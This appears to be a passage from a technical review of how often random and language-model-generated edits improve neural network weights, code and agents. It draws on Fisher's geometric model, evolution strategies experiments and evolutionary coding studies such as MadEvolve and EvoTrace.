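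The models in that study used float16, which has only five exponent bits, and the position of the flipped bit again mattered most. In tests on temporary values, a flip in the highest exponent bit cut one model's accuracy on yes-or-no questions from 84.0% to 62.8%. Flips in other positions left accuracy between 80.5% and 92.9%. Huang and colleagues found bfloat16 the most fragile format they tried and whole-number formats the most robust, since whole numbers have no exponent to corrupt.

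The damage also depends on the model's structure. Some large models are made of many sub-networks, called experts, and use only a few for each word. Flips in the weights did less damage to one such model because many landed in experts that the task did not use. The part that chooses the experts was very sensitive, but it holds less than 0.1% of the weights.

Random bit flips can badly damage a model even when its weights are stored as whole numbers. In *Rotated Robustness*, Liu and Chen (2026) tested OPT-125M, a small older model, with its weights stored as 8-bit whole numbers. In each of 500 trials, they flipped each bit in the model's main layers with a probability of 3 in 10,000. They then measured perplexity, which is roughly how many words the model is choosing among at each step. Perplexity stayed close to normal in most trials, but it rose above 100 in 26 of the 500 (5.2%) and reached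 6,442 in the worst one.

The main layers of OPT-125M hold about 85 million weights, so at this rate about 200,000 bits flipped in each trial. Liu and Chen analyzed several of the failed trials and found single flips that could cause the collapse alone. If one flip was responsible for each of the 26 failures, only about one flip in four million caused a collapse.

The fatal flips that were traced all affected weights that multiply the same internal signal. This signal reached about 6, while neighbouring signals mostly stayed between −0.2 and 0.2, so an error in one of these weights had about 30 times the usual effect.

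Adding noise to every weight and flipping a bit in one weight produce very different distributions of effects. Small noise changes many answers a little, so its effects form a broad hump around or somewhat below zero. Most single bit flips have no measurable effect and a few do severe damage, which produces a tall spike at zero and a thin tail of large losses. Fault studies measure damage and do not count improvements, but measurable improvements from single flips must be very rare. In the tests on Llama-3.2-1B, flips in the sign and digit bits had no significant effect on accuracy until they had altered thousands of weights and far more temporary values at once, so one such flip is very unlikely to raise a test score measurably.

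## How does the beneficial fraction change with the size of the edit and the quality of the agent?

Small edits help more often than large ones, and the better an agent already is, the smaller the share of edits that improve it. Ronald Fisher derived both rules in 1930 from a geometric model of adaptation. Fisher's model describes the effects of random noise in a language model's weights fairly well, but only if most of the weights hardly matter. It also helps explain a 2026 result in which a language model kept improving even though almost none of the copies with noise added to their weights scored higher than it did.

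### Fisher's geometric model

Suppose an organism has n traits, such as body size and running speed. It is then a point in n-dimensional space, with one coordinate per trait. One combination of traits is best, and fitness falls as the distance d from that optimum grows. A mutation moves the point a distance r in a random direction, and it is beneficial if the point ends up closer to the optimum.

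If θ is the angle between the mutation and the straight line to the optimum, the law of cosines gives the new distance d′:

d′² = d² + r² − 2dr cos θ

So d′ is smaller than d only if

cos θ > r / 2d

Here cos θ is the share of the mutation's length that points towards the optimum. *The probability of improvement in Fisher's geometric model* (2015) explains that a mutation helps only if this share exceeds the mutation's length divided by twice the distance to the optimum. A long mutation can therefore do harm even if it points partly towards the optimum, because it also moves the organism a long way sideways.

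In a space with many dimensions, nearly every random direction is almost perpendicular to the line to the optimum, and cos θ follows a bell curve with mean zero and standard deviation 1/√n. The probability that it exceeds r/2d is then

P(beneficial) ≈ 1 − Φ(r√n / 2d)

where Φ(x) is the probability that a draw from a standard bell curve falls below x. Hwang, Park and Krug (2016), in *Genotypic complexity of Fisher's geometric model*, note that the formula also holds if each trait changes by an independent random amount from a bell curve, which is how experimenters add noise to weights.

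With n = 100, r = 0.1 and d = 1, r√n/(2d) is 0.5 and 31% of mutations help. Raising r to 0.4 lowers the share to about 2%. Halving d, the distance to the optimum, while r stays at 0.1 lowers the share to 16%.

| Size of mutation, r | d = 1 | d = 0.5 | d = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 40% | 31% | 16% |
| 0.1 | 31% | 16% | 2.3% |
| 0.2 | 16% | 2.3% | 0.003% |
| 0.4 | 2.3% | 0.003% | almost 0 |

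Halving the distance d has the same effect on the beneficial share as doubling the size of the mutation. As d shrinks, large mutations therefore stop helping long before small ones do. When d falls from 1 to 0.5, the beneficial share drops by about a quarter for the smallest mutations in the table and by a factor of about 700 for the largest.

Under Fisher's assumptions, the beneficial share approaches 50% as mutations shrink but never exceeds it. Dufour and colleagues found that adding noise to parts of one language model improved 92–98% of copies. That would be impossible under these assumptions, which is another reason to suspect that the original model scored low by chance or had a recurring fault.

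Fisher concluded that complex organisms adapt through small mutations. Later biologists qualified this, because a mutation with a tiny benefit s usually disappears by chance before it can spread (its chance of survival is about 2s). If s is proportional to the reduction in squared distance to the optimum, then with n = 100 and d = 1, a mutation is most likely to both help and survive when r is about 0.12. About 27% of mutations of that size help. A search that scores agents on a limited number of tasks has a similar problem, since it can't distinguish tiny improvements from luck.

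### How realistic are the assumptions?

Fisher assumed a single optimum and made fitness depend only on the distance from it, so every direction matters equally. In his model, each mutation changes all the traits at once. According to *Model genotype–phenotype mappings and the algorithmic structure of evolution*, he did not specify how often mutations of each size occur. His formula therefore gives the beneficial share for mutations of a given size, but not for all the mutations an organism produces.

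Code edits fit these assumptions badly. About a third of random code edits are neutral and some stop the program from running, but in Fisher's model no mutation is exactly neutral and none is lethal. Code and prompts also change in discrete steps. Hwang and colleagues studied a version of the model with a fixed list of mutations, each of which an organism either has or lacks. Although the underlying landscape has one smooth peak, many combinations of these mutations are dead ends, where adding or removing any single mutation lowers fitness. The number of dead ends grows exponentially with the length of the list.

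The prediction that better-adapted organisms have fewer improvements left has some experimental support. *Evolutionary stalling and a limit on the power of natural selection* reports an experiment in which bacteria evolved from six founder strains that differed in how well their protein-making machinery worked. Populations from three of the strains acquired 5, 10 and 12 mutations in that machinery, and populations from the other three acquired none. The number of mutations correlated negatively with the founder's initial fitness (−0.993). However, the team could count only mutations that had spread, so this is an indirect measure of how many beneficial mutations arose.

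A change of environment can move the optimum away again. *Influenza Virus Drug Resistance* compares influenza populations with and without the antiviral drug oseltamivir. The average beneficial mutation had an estimated selection coefficient (s) of 0.026 with the drug and 0.016 without it. The largest had an s of 0.288 with the drug and 0.117 without it. An agent that has adapted to one set of tasks should likewise have more improvements available after the tasks change.

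### How many dimensions does a language model have?

Noise in the weights resembles Fisher's mutations more closely, because it moves every weight at once in a random direction. But the number of weights can't be the right value of n. Suppose a model has 7 billion weights, and every weight has to change by 1, much more than most weights' current size, to reach the best possible version. With noise of σ = 0.001, r√n/2d is then about 42, and fewer than one noisy copy in 10³⁸⁰ would be an improvement. Yet Gröger and colleagues found large gains in at least 4.5% of the noisy copies of a model of this size.

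Liang, Song and colleagues (2026) propose in *The Blessing of Dimensionality in LLM Fine-tuning* that only a small number of directions in weight space matter. A small move in one of these "stiff" directions changes the score a lot, while even a large move in a "flat" direction changes it very little. If a model has 100 stiff directions and billions of flat ones, noise would affect it about as it would affect an organism with 100 traits, and adding more flat directions would not make improvements rarer.

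Several older results fit this idea. *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta, 2020) found that developers could fine-tune common language models about as well as usual while searching a space with far fewer dimensions than the model has weights. Gan and Isola cite an extreme case from 2026, in which Morris and colleagues taught a model mathematical reasoning tasks by updating only 13 parameters.

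To test the idea, Liang and colleagues made 240 noisy copies of each of four Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 to 7 billion weights, for each task and noise level. They then calculated the average gain from choosing the best of N copies. The gains levelled off at around 30 to 40 copies for every model size, on school mathematics, science questions and a test of pronouns. If improvements became rarer as models grew, larger models would have needed more copies.

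This evidence is weaker than it looks because the gains would level off in any case. The best of 30 draws from any bell curve is about 2.0 standard deviations above the average, and the best of 60 is only about 2.3 above. The team also chose and scored the best copy on the same questions, so the winner's curse inflates the gains. The results suggest that suitably small noise is no more damaging to larger models than to smaller ones, which agrees with Gan and Isola's finding that larger models tolerate noise better. But Liang and colleagues did not measure the curvature, and it is still unknown how many directions matter.

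### The evolution strategies paradox

Evolution strategies train a model by making many copies of it with random noise added to the weights, scoring each copy, and moving the weights towards a score-weighted average of the noise. *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (2025) describes a version that can fine-tune models with billions of weights using only 30 noisy copies per step, whereas earlier versions had used thousands. Researchers had assumed that searching the weights this way would be very inefficient for large models.

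*The Evolution Strategies Paradox* (Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2026) showed that the method works even when none of the 30 offspring beat the parent, so it doesn't need a few better offspring to move towards.

They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for 500 steps on small Sudoku puzzles and, in a separate run, on Countdown. At each step they made 30 offspring by adding noise with σ = 0.001 and scored them on the same 800 problems at a sampling temperature of zero. They also scored the parent, which the method doesn't normally require.

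At first, a sizeable share of the offspring beat the parent. Partway through training, this share fell to about zero, but the parent's score kept rising. The same happened with OLMo 2 7B on Sudoku and with a network of 60,000 weights trained from random weights to recognise handwritten digits. The effect was strongest with a large, fixed set of problems. With fewer problems, more offspring beat the parent by luck. Dailey and colleagues report that the effect can also occur on held-out problems.

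To see why the offspring were worse, the team saved the model every 100 steps, made 300 offspring from each saved version and varied the size of the noise. Before training, larger noise spread the scores out but hardly changed the average. By step 100, larger noise consistently lowered the average. By step 500, offspring with σ = 0.001 scored several standard deviations below the parent on Sudoku, while some with much smaller noise still beat the parent.

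Fisher's model predicts this pattern. Training brings the parent closer to an optimum, so noise of a fixed size helps less often. The mathematical model that Dailey and colleagues use even contains his formula as a special case. They calculate how far the average offspring falls below the parent, measured in standard deviations of the offspring's scores. If all n directions are equally curved, the scores contain no measurement noise and r is much smaller than d, this gap is

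gap = r√n / 2d

and the share of offspring that beat the parent is 1 − Φ(gap).

The gap also gives a rough minimum for the number of directions that matter. In their model, the effective number of curved directions is at least twice the square of the gap. With a gap of 3, all 30 offspring are worse than the parent in about 96% of steps, so a run in which this happens almost every time needs at least 18 such directions and could have far more. "A small number of directions" must therefore mean small compared with billions, not two or three.

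### Why averaging bad offspring gives a good step

The method converts each offspring's score R into a standardised score Z, which is its distance from the average offspring in standard deviations. The change to the parent's weights is then

step = (α / N) × (Z₁ε₁ + Z₂ε₂ + … + Z_Nε_N)

where N is the number of offspring, ε is the noise that produced each one before scaling by σ, and α sets the size of the step.

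The parent's score does not appear in this formula. Suppose the parent solves 640 of the 800 problems and its offspring solve 580 on average. An offspring that solves 600 gets a positive weight, which moves the parent in the direction of that offspring's noise, while one that solves 560 gets a negative weight, which moves the parent away from its noise. Both offspring are worse than the parent, but the difference in their scores shows which direction is better.

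The comparison works because random noise in so many dimensions has almost the same length each time, typically varying by less than 0.001% with 7 billion weights. Moving so far from the parent therefore lowers every offspring's score by a similar amount, and subtracting their average score removes this shared loss. To check that the remaining differences are informative, Dailey and colleagues tested the same 300 directions with small and large noise. Directions that did relatively well with large noise also tended to do relatively well with small noise, even when every offspring with large noise was worse than the parent.

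The step is also much shorter than the noise that produced it. With the team's settings (α = 0.0005), it is about 7.6 units long, while each offspring is about 84 units from the parent (0.001 × √7,000,000,000). Only about 0.001 units of an offspring's noise lie along the direction of steepest improvement, and that part is as likely to point the wrong way as the right way. In the average, the other parts of the noise mostly cancel because they point in unrelated directions, while the useful parts add up. The useful part of the step is at most 0.0005 units on average, but it tends to point the right way. Because the penalty grows with the square of the distance, the step's penalty is only about 1/120 of that from an offspring's noise.

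Even so, the parent moves about 15,000 times as far in irrelevant directions as in the useful one. The expected gain per step is approximately

gain = αρG − α²C / 2N

Here G is how steeply the score rises in the best direction, ρ is the correlation between the offspring's scores and how far they moved in that direction, and C is the total curvature over all directions. Adding offspring reduces the penalty but leaves the first term unchanged, so the benefit levels off once the penalty is small. In the Sudoku experiment, it leveled off at about 30 offspring.

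Fewer than thirty offspring per step can be enough. Cho and Han (2026), in *Reward-Aware Population Scaling of Evolutionary Strategies in LLM Fine-Tuning*, improved models of 0.5 to 7 billion weights with only two, after they stopped standardising the scores. With two offspring, the standardised scores are always +1 and −1 unless there is a tie, so a difference of one lucky answer causes as large a step as a difference of a hundred. Without standardising, a small difference causes a small step.

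Edits that are almost neutral on their own can apparently do noticeable damage together. Liang and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-weight model on 100 mathematics problems and found that its training score rose and then declined. Their explanation is that the stiff directions improve quickly, while random movement in the flat directions builds up slowly until the harm it does exceeds any further gains. A simulation with 16 stiff and 112 flat directions showed the same rise and fall, and the decline was smaller with larger populations.

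### Copying the best offspring or pooling them all

When Dailey and colleagues tried smaller noise on Sudoku (σ = 0.0001 and σ = 0.00025), a larger fraction of offspring beat the parent, as Fisher's formula predicts, but the parent improved much less over the whole run. Even a tiny change to the weights flips some answers for no systematic reason, and when the noise is small, these flips hide the difference between good and bad directions.

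The team also tested whether following the single best offspring works as well as averaging. At each step, they picked the best of 30 offspring with σ = 0.001, shrank its noise to the length of a normal step and added it to the parent. The parent improved, but significantly less than with averaging. If the score changes linearly and is measured without noise, the useful part of the best offspring's noise is about 2.04 times its typical size, while averaging 30 offspring improves the ratio of useful to useless movement by a factor of √30 ≈ 5.5. Averaging therefore makes about 2.7 times as much progress with steps of the same length.

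Following the best offspring worked only because the team scaled down that offspring's noise. A lineage that copies its best offspring would inherit the full noise and its full penalty. The agent would get worse if the best offspring always replaced the parent, and it would stop changing if only offspring better than the parent could replace it. A population that pools information from all its members can therefore keep improving when the beneficial fraction is near zero, while one that only copies its best member would need smaller edits to do so.

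Pooling requires something to compare the copies' scores, work out how each copy differs from the parent and combine the differences. The copies would not have to exchange billions of weights, because a computer can regenerate the noise from a short random seed. But pooling relies on averaging the changes, which is easy for weights, while there is no obvious way to average two rewritten prompts or two edited pieces of code. The beneficial fraction therefore limits progress more directly for prompts and code.

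### Comparison with bacteria

Bacteria in a constant environment also have fewer improvements left as they adapt, but their beneficial fraction falls much more slowly. In the *E. coli* that Couce and colleagues studied, the fraction took 15,000 generations to fall by about half, whereas the fraction of noise that helped the language models fell to almost zero within 500 training steps. The size of the edits probably explains part of this difference, since an insertion usually disables one gene and leaves thousands of others alone. Every training step also changes the parent, while the bacteria had accumulated only a few beneficial mutations by generation 2,000.

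Fisher's formula gives a rough estimate of how much closer the bacteria came to the optimum. His model has no neutral mutations, so we count only the insertions with a measurable effect. Of these, 25% helped the ancestor, 17% helped bacteria that had evolved for 2,000 generations and 14% helped those that had evolved for 15,000. If the size of the mutations and the number of traits stayed the same, the distance to the optimum shrank by 29% in the first 2,000 generations and by 37% over all 15,000.

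The model fits the timing of the gains less well. In a common version, the logarithm of fitness falls with the square of the distance, so about 80% of the gain in log fitness over 15,000 generations should have come in the first 2,000. The actual figure was about 55%, since fitness had risen by roughly 25% by then and 50% by the end. Uncertainty in the beneficial shares could explain some of the mismatch.

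Fisher's model fails more clearly on mutations that stop being beneficial. In the model they become harmful, but in the bacteria most became neutral. Couce and colleagues suggest that this is because many beneficial mutations have the same effect. These mutations often occurred in the same operon, a group of genes that the cell switches on together. Once one mutation has changed a process, another that changes it in the same way adds no benefit. The same should be true of format repairs in language models.

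In the adapted bacteria, the sizes of the remaining benefits followed an exponential distribution, in which mutations become rarer by the same factor with each fixed increase in benefit. The ancestor's beneficial mutations did not fit this distribution. A second population, which had adapted through different mutations, changed in much the same way.

Mutations that had helped the ancestor were no more likely to help the adapted bacteria than randomly sampled mutations. *Universal Features of Fitness Landscapes Across Fitness Landscape Models* (Lifschytz, 2025) found the same pattern in a second set of measurements from the long-running experiment, and reproduced it in simulations of Fisher's model and of two different models in which genes act as switches that affect one another. Because all three models produce the pattern, it can't be used to determine which is right, but it may be general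 enough to apply to agents.

New improvements have continued to replace the old ones. According to *Microbial Experimental Evolution*, all twelve populations were still adapting after 61,500 generations, although biologists might once have expected them to reach peak fitness within a few thousand.

How easily a mutation arises also affects which improvements spread in a population. Couce and colleagues found that, in the twelve populations, how often mutations in a gene became common had a correlation of 0.71 with the number of different mutations that could produce the benefit, but only 0.26 with the size of the benefit in the ancestor. More than half of the early successful mutations probably disabled a gene, since many more mutations can break a gene than refine it. Among blind edits to an agent, the first improvements to spread may likewise delete something the agent no longer needs.

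## How much more often do edits written by a language model help?

A language model's edits improve code more often than blind edits do. In a test that used the same procedure for both, the model's edits were 1.2 to 2.8 times as likely to make a Java program faster. The gap is far wider when an improvement needs several changes at once, because blind edits almost never get them all right. In a recent system that evolves scientific code, 13–30% of the model's edits improved the program they changed. However, models tend to repeat the same few edits, so they can run out of improvements while blind edits are still finding new ones.

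### Why these edits are not random

Unlike a blind operator, a language model reads the parent before editing it, and it has learned from a vast amount of human code which changes programmers tend to make. Its edits therefore usually follow the programming language's grammar and refer to variables that exist. *Genetic Algorithms with Optimization Guided Operators* (2026) describes them as proposals from a learned operator, unlike the random mutations of older evolutionary search.

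Most systems also include the results of earlier versions in the prompt, and coding systems often add the error messages from the last run. In one task from *What Makes an LLM a Good Optimizer?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked models to find short round trips through 30 or 60 cities. Each prompt contained the distances, up to three earlier routes with their lengths, and a request for a better route.

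A model can also serve as a mutation operator without being given the goal. *Evolution through Large Models* (Lehman, Jain and colleagues, 2022) used a model trained on changes that programmers had made to their code, each paired with a commit message, the programmer's short note explaining the change. To obtain a mutation, the team gave the model a program and a made-up message such as "Small change to make_walker function". The team never asked for an improvement in these messages. The model produced changes that a person might plausibly make, and selection determined which ones to keep.

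### Direct comparisons with blind edits

Lehman and colleagues tested their operator on a short function that reports whether the number of ones among four bits is odd. They planted up to five bugs in it, four wrong variable names and one wrong divisor, and counted how often a single edit repaired everything. The success rate of blind edits fell exponentially with the number of bugs, and none of 100,000 blind edits repaired all five. The language model, which had only 300 million weights, repaired all five in some attempts. Its success rate dropped noticeably only when they added the fifth bug, the wrong divisor.

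If a blind edit fixes one bug with probability p, it fixes k unrelated bugs with probability roughly pᵏ. But the bugs are related for a reader who recognises the function, because knowing that each of the four variables should appear once is enough to correct all the names. The test overstates the model's advantage, since the function is a standard exercise in this field. Still, many real improvements also need several changes that are useless on their own, like the paired repair in the Java date library.

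*Enhancing Genetic Improvement Mutations Using Large Language Models* (Brownlee, Callan and colleagues, 2023) reports a more realistic comparison. The researchers connected GPT-3.5 Turbo to Gin, the tool behind the million random Java patches described earlier, and tried to speed up JCodec, a video library. They gave the model a block of code and asked for five different versions of it, without saying that the aim was speed. One kind of blind edit copied, deleted, replaced or swapped statements, and another inserted a command such as "break" or "return", which ends a loop or function early. The search kept any patch that passed the tests and ran faster, then continued from that patch.

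| Source of edits | Patches tried | Passed all tests | Ran faster | Largest gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blind statement edits | 990 | 10.6% | 7.2% | 508 ms |
| Blind insertions | 948 | 27.8% | 14.3% | 313 ms |
| Model, medium prompt | 990 | 52.5% | 16.6% | 395 ms |
| Model, prompt with an example | 990 | 37.3% | 19.8% | 316 ms |

(With a third, minimal prompt, only 2 of 990 patches passed, mostly because Gin could not find usable code in the replies.)

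The model's lead is much larger for passing tests than for gaining speed. Among patches that passed, 68% of the blind statement edits made JCodec faster, compared with 32% of the model's rewrites under the medium prompt. The model's advantage therefore came mainly from breaking the program less often. Under the other prompt, which included an edit that had already sped up JCodec, 53% of the model's passing patches were faster, so some knowledge of the goal may have helped.

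All the shares in the "ran faster" column are probably too high. Run times vary by chance. The search also built on each speed-up, so a harmless later edit could count as an improvement because of an earlier one.

A follow-up, *Large language model based mutations in genetic improvement* (Brownlee, Callan and colleagues, 2025), tested three models on five Java projects. With the best prompt, 77% of GPT-3.5 Turbo's edits passed the tests, compared with 31% for Mistral, a smaller model. The rate for TinyDolphin, a much smaller one, was 7%, below the 12% for blind statement edits. Some of the failed replies contained Python or PHP instead of Java, and others contained no code. This time a model's edit produced the largest speed-up in every project, including JCodec.

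Blind edits are much faster, though. On a networking library, testing 1,000 of them took as long as testing 127 edits from GPT-3.5 or 11 from Mistral. At the average pass rates, that time yields about 120 working versions from blind edits, 98 from GPT-3.5 and 3 from Mistral. The difference in speed nearly disappears when the tests themselves are slow. On another project, GPT-3.5 added only 5% to the total time.

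All three models are now old, and current ones would surely break fewer programs. A newer paper, *EvoMO-SR* (2026), tests a system that searches for equations to fit data. It reports more accurate equations when a language model makes the mutations than when a standard operator replaces random parts of the equation, but the test covered only two datasets with five runs each.

### How often edits beat their parent in current systems

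*MadEvolve* (2026) gives one of the few direct counts. The system uses seven models from Google and OpenAI to improve algorithms for analysing cosmological data. Its developers report the share of all edits, including those that crashed, that scored above their parent:

| Task | Edits | Ran without errors | Beat the parent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstructing the early universe, from a simple method | 1,165 | 77.0% | 30.4% |
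| The same, from the best human method | 386 | 83.7% | 29.8% |
| Recovering signals from hydrogen gas | 342 | 85.7% | 24.8% |
| Predicting the effects of hot gas | 233 | 54.5% | 13.4% |

Overall, about 27% of the 2,126 edits improved on their parent. Blind code edits fixed a given bug far less often, between one in 200 and one in 13,000 times, but here even a tiny gain counts as an improvement.

Two features of the system also raise its count. It optimizes each program's numerical settings before scoring it, so an edit with a good idea but badly chosen numbers can still succeed. It also keeps some weaker programs as parents to preserve variety, and these are easier to beat.

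The first two rows are surprising, since a better parent should have fewer improvements left. However, the run that began with the simple method raised its score by 22.8%, while the run that began with the best human method raised it by only 2.8%. The fraction of beneficial edits can stay high while the gains shrink because an edit counts as beneficial however small its gain.

The results also depend on the task. In *Fitness Landscape of Large Language Model-Assisted Automated Algorithm Search*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) examined the programs that models generated for six tasks. In most of the packing or routing tasks, about 80% of the programs scored within the best fifth of the range. When the task was to find an equation for bacterial growth, 98% of the programs were far from the best, because even a small change to an equation can ruin its fit.

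### What the successful edits change

*What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) has the most detailed record of such searches. Its dataset, EvoTrace, covers 121 runs of four systems with five language models. The tasks were six mathematical problems, such as packing circles into a square, and ten programming-contest problems. Each run made about 100 attempts, and together the runs produced 10,672 programs.

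The team does not report what share of all edits raised the score. The nearest figure in its appendices is for GEPA, the only one of the four systems that rejected programs outright. GEPA accepted about 400 of 2,108 edits, or 19%. It normally accepts an edit only if the new program first beats its parent in a quick test, so this is a rough estimate of the share of edits that help. It falls within the range for MadEvolve.

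Pelleriti and colleagues had a language model sort every edit into one or more of nine types. For each type they calculated an odds ratio, which compares the odds of a higher score for edits of that type with the odds for other edits:

| Type of edit | What it does | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|
| External dependency | Adds or removes a software library | 3.58 |
| Efficiency | Computes the same result at lower cost | 1.61 |
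| Architectural change | Replaces a core part of the algorithm | 1.55 |
| Hyperparameter tuning | Changes numerical settings | lower |
| Local refinement | Adjusts a routine without changing its role | lower |
| Composition | Adds a component beside the existing ones | lower |
| Bug fix | Corrects a fault | lower |
| Pruning | Removes a component | lower |
| Refactor | Reorganises code without changing its behaviour | lower |

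If other edits raise the score 20% of the time, an odds ratio of 3.58 means that edits involving a library raise it 47% of the time, and an odds ratio of 1.61 means 29%. The 3.58 is uncertain because it rests on only 104 edits, and because this was the only type on which the model and a researcher did not agree well when the researcher relabelled 200 edits without seeing the model's answers. Edits involving a library also tend to make several changes at once. In one, the model imported a library for numerical optimisation and rewrote the whole program around it.

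Pelleriti and colleagues conclude that the searches devote most of their effort to types of edit that seldom help, especially changes to numerical settings. But these changes were 1.32 times as common among record-setting edits as among all edits. They account for many of the records, though they may help less often than new algorithms do.

Some apparent improvements only repair a broken parent program. In one contest problem, an edit that moved a definition earlier in the file raised the score by 9,248 points. The move can't have improved the algorithm, so the parent probably failed to compile. A search that uses broken programs as parents will record many such gains, so a larger fraction of its edits will appear beneficial than in a search that starts every edit from a working program.

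To test how much changing only the numbers could improve a program, the team took 36 programs from the middle of runs on the mathematical problems. A language model chose numerical settings in each program, typically six, and suggested a range for each. A standard optimiser then tried 24 combinations, the first eight at random. This improved 22 of the 36 programs. In 15 cases the team could compare the tuned program with the best score of the entire run, and it matched or beat that score in 13. On one geometry problem, the run had reached 0.521 after 100 attempts, while the tuned program scored 0.886. Once a program has the right structure, a short numerical search that doesn't analyse the code can apparently replace many of the language model's later edits.

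### Are the improvements repeatable and real?

Pelleriti and colleagues also tested whether breakthroughs were luck. They took 36 points where a run had set a new record and gave a model the original prompt ten more times for each. The new programs nearly always ran but almost never matched the original line for line. Their median score was 76% of the original's.

This doesn't establish the team's interpretation that the gain comes more from the prompt than from the specific program, because the 76% is a share of the record score rather than of the improvement over the parent. If the parent had scored 90 and the record was 100, a replay that scored 76 would be worse than the parent. In one of the examples, replays reached 96% of the record by going back to something like the parent. To test the interpretation, we would need to know how often a replay beat the parent, which the summary doesn't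 give.

The searches on the contest problems used only public test cases, but the contest ranks programs on private ones. The team rescored 30 runs on the private tests. The final program was rated higher than the starting program in 9 runs, lower in 9 and the same in 12. On one problem, OpenEvolve's program gained 1,606 rating points and ShinkaEvolve's lost 1,610, although both had improved on the public tests. As with prompts that win on 16 selection tasks, a large share of the measured improvements did not carry over to new cases.

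Even real improvements often don't lead to the best program in a run. That program was typically only four edits away from the starting program on the contest problems and six on the mathematical ones. The other 90 or more attempts in a typical run were on branches that contributed nothing directly to it.

### Which models make good mutation operators?

A model that is good at solving problems is not always good at improving existing solutions. *Satori-SWE* (2025) found that models fine-tuned in the usual way to repair software struggled to improve a repair somebody else had started. Zhang and colleagues studied this difference with 15 models on eight tasks, including the round trips, writing prompts, fitting equations and packing items into bins. Every model started from the same solutions and had 30 generations to improve them. The team analysed about 72,000 candidates.

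They compared several possible predictors of a model's final score. The share of generations that set a new record explained 20% of the variation, the model's ability to solve the task without any evolution explained 10%, and the novelty of its proposals explained 0.1%. The first result is partly true by definition, since a run's final best score is its starting best plus all the gains from new records. But it also shows that many small gains usually added up to more than a few large ones.

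The team also measured the local refinement rate, which is similar to the beneficial fraction. It is the share of working offspring that beat the parents shown in the prompt. Adding it to a prediction based on problem-solving ability and edit size raised the explained variation from 20% to 37%. Models that made larger edits did worse on average, but this effect disappeared once the team took the refinement rate into account. Large edits seem to hurt because they are less likely to be improvements, as in Fisher's model.

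The team also replaced some of a good refiner's offspring with offspring from a poor refiner that solved problems about equally well. Results got steadily worse on the 60-city trips and one packing task as the poor refiner's share grew. The effect was weaker on a prompt-writing task. The two models probably differ in other ways too, so the experiment doesn't fully isolate the effect of refinement.

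Mistral's 24-billion-weight model had the best average result after evolution, although GPT-4o was clearly better at solving the tasks directly. The models in this study are all fairly old, but newer ones seem to follow the same pattern. In MadEvolve, 27.9% of edits from the most capable models beat their parent, compared with 26.3% for cheaper, lighter models. Gemini 3 Flash, one of the light models, had the highest rate at 32.9%, and GPT-5 had the lowest at 20.4%. The ranking is approximate because not every model worked on every task.

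### What happens without selection

All these searches discard bad edits, which makes it hard to see what the model would do without selection. In *Mutation Without Variation*, Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026) removed selection by accepting every valid program, however badly it performed. They gave a model a short program that steers an agent through a grid, asked it to mutate the program, then asked it to mutate the result, and so on for 300 steps. The model saw the current program and the list of permitted commands, but no scores or history.

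The team counted how many different programs each chain visited, and how many different structures. Two programs have the same structure if they differ only in details such as whether the agent turns left or right. For comparison, a blind operator replaced random parts of the program. The next table shows its results beside the averages for four of the instructions given to Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite:

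| Operator | Different programs | Different structures |
|---|---|---|
| Blind replacement | about 270 | about 143 |
| Model, "exploratory modifications" | 269 | 140 |
| Model, "minor but meaningful modifications" | 52 | 6 |
| Model, "slightly restructured" | 44 | 16 |
| Model, "a small mutation applied" | 52 | 1.7 |

Most of the 50 instructions tested gave results like those in the bottom three rows. In 87% of the chains, the model visited fewer than 20 structures in 300 steps. Many chains ended up alternating between two programs. Instructions that seemed to mean the same thing could produce very different results.

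The variety of programs differed even more between models than between instructions. In one chain, Claude Sonnet 4 produced only 6 programs, all with the same structure. GPT-5 Mini, when allowed to reason before answering, produced up to 301 programs and 225 structures, more than the blind operator. The team ran each combination of model and instruction only once in this comparison, but models that explored widely under one instruction generally did under the others too.

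A model asked for "a small mutation" is arguably just following the instruction when it keeps the structure, but that doesn't explain why it returned to the same 52 programs. The experiment also used a tiny artificial language, and programs in a language the models know better might vary more.

EvoTrace contains signs of the same pattern in ordinary searches with selection. In a typical run, about 30% of the lines the model added were ones that an earlier edit in the same lineage had deleted. The model usually restored a line only about five attempts after its deletion. In one run, it changed a setting from 0.99992 to 0.99988, later restored the original value, then removed and restored it once more. The share of restored lines rose over time in 118 of the 121 runs.

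Both findings are somewhat weaker than they look. Pelleriti and colleagues describe the restored lines as exact copies, but according to an appendix, the 30% also includes comments, blank space and lines that differ only in their numbers. The rise over time is partly automatic, because the list of deleted lines that a new line could match keeps growing.

### How an operator with a high beneficial fraction can run out

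The beneficial fraction counts repeated edits. If a model proposes the same good edit 30 times in 100 attempts and no other edit helps, its beneficial fraction is 30%, but it has found only one improvement. When Brownlee and colleagues drew 1,000 edits of each kind to JCodec's original code, 292 of the model's edits passed the tests under the medium prompt, compared with 166 blind insertions. After they removed duplicates, 154 of the model's edits and 161 insertions remained.

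Suppose an operator proposes edit i with probability pᵢ. Its beneficial fraction is the sum of pᵢ over all the edits that help. The expected number of different improvements after n attempts is

different improvements = sum of [1 − (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ] over all the edits that help

Imagine a language model that always proposes one of ten edits to a certain program, each with a probability of 10%, and that three of the ten help. Its beneficial fraction is 30%. A blind operator chooses among 10,000 possible edits, of which 50 help, so its beneficial fraction is 0.5%. The expected numbers of different improvements are:

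| Attempts | Language model | Blind operator |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2.6 | 0.1 |
| 100 | 3.0 | 0.5 |
| 1,000 | 3.0 | 4.8 |
| 10,000 | 3.0 | 31.6 |

The language model produces far more helpful edits at first, but after about 620 attempts the blind operator has produced more. If each blind edit also takes less time and money, the blind operator catches up sooner when measured by time or money instead of attempts.

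This example holds the parent fixed. In a real search, an improved offspring becomes the new parent, and the model can propose a new set of edits. Progress continues as long as some of these are new improvements, but it stops if the model mostly proposes returning to an earlier program, as in the chains that alternated between two programs. If one of the two programs is better, half of the edits in such a chain are beneficial, but the chain makes no progress. With selection, the search keeps the better program and rejects every edit that returns to the worse one, so the beneficial fraction drops from 50% to zero.

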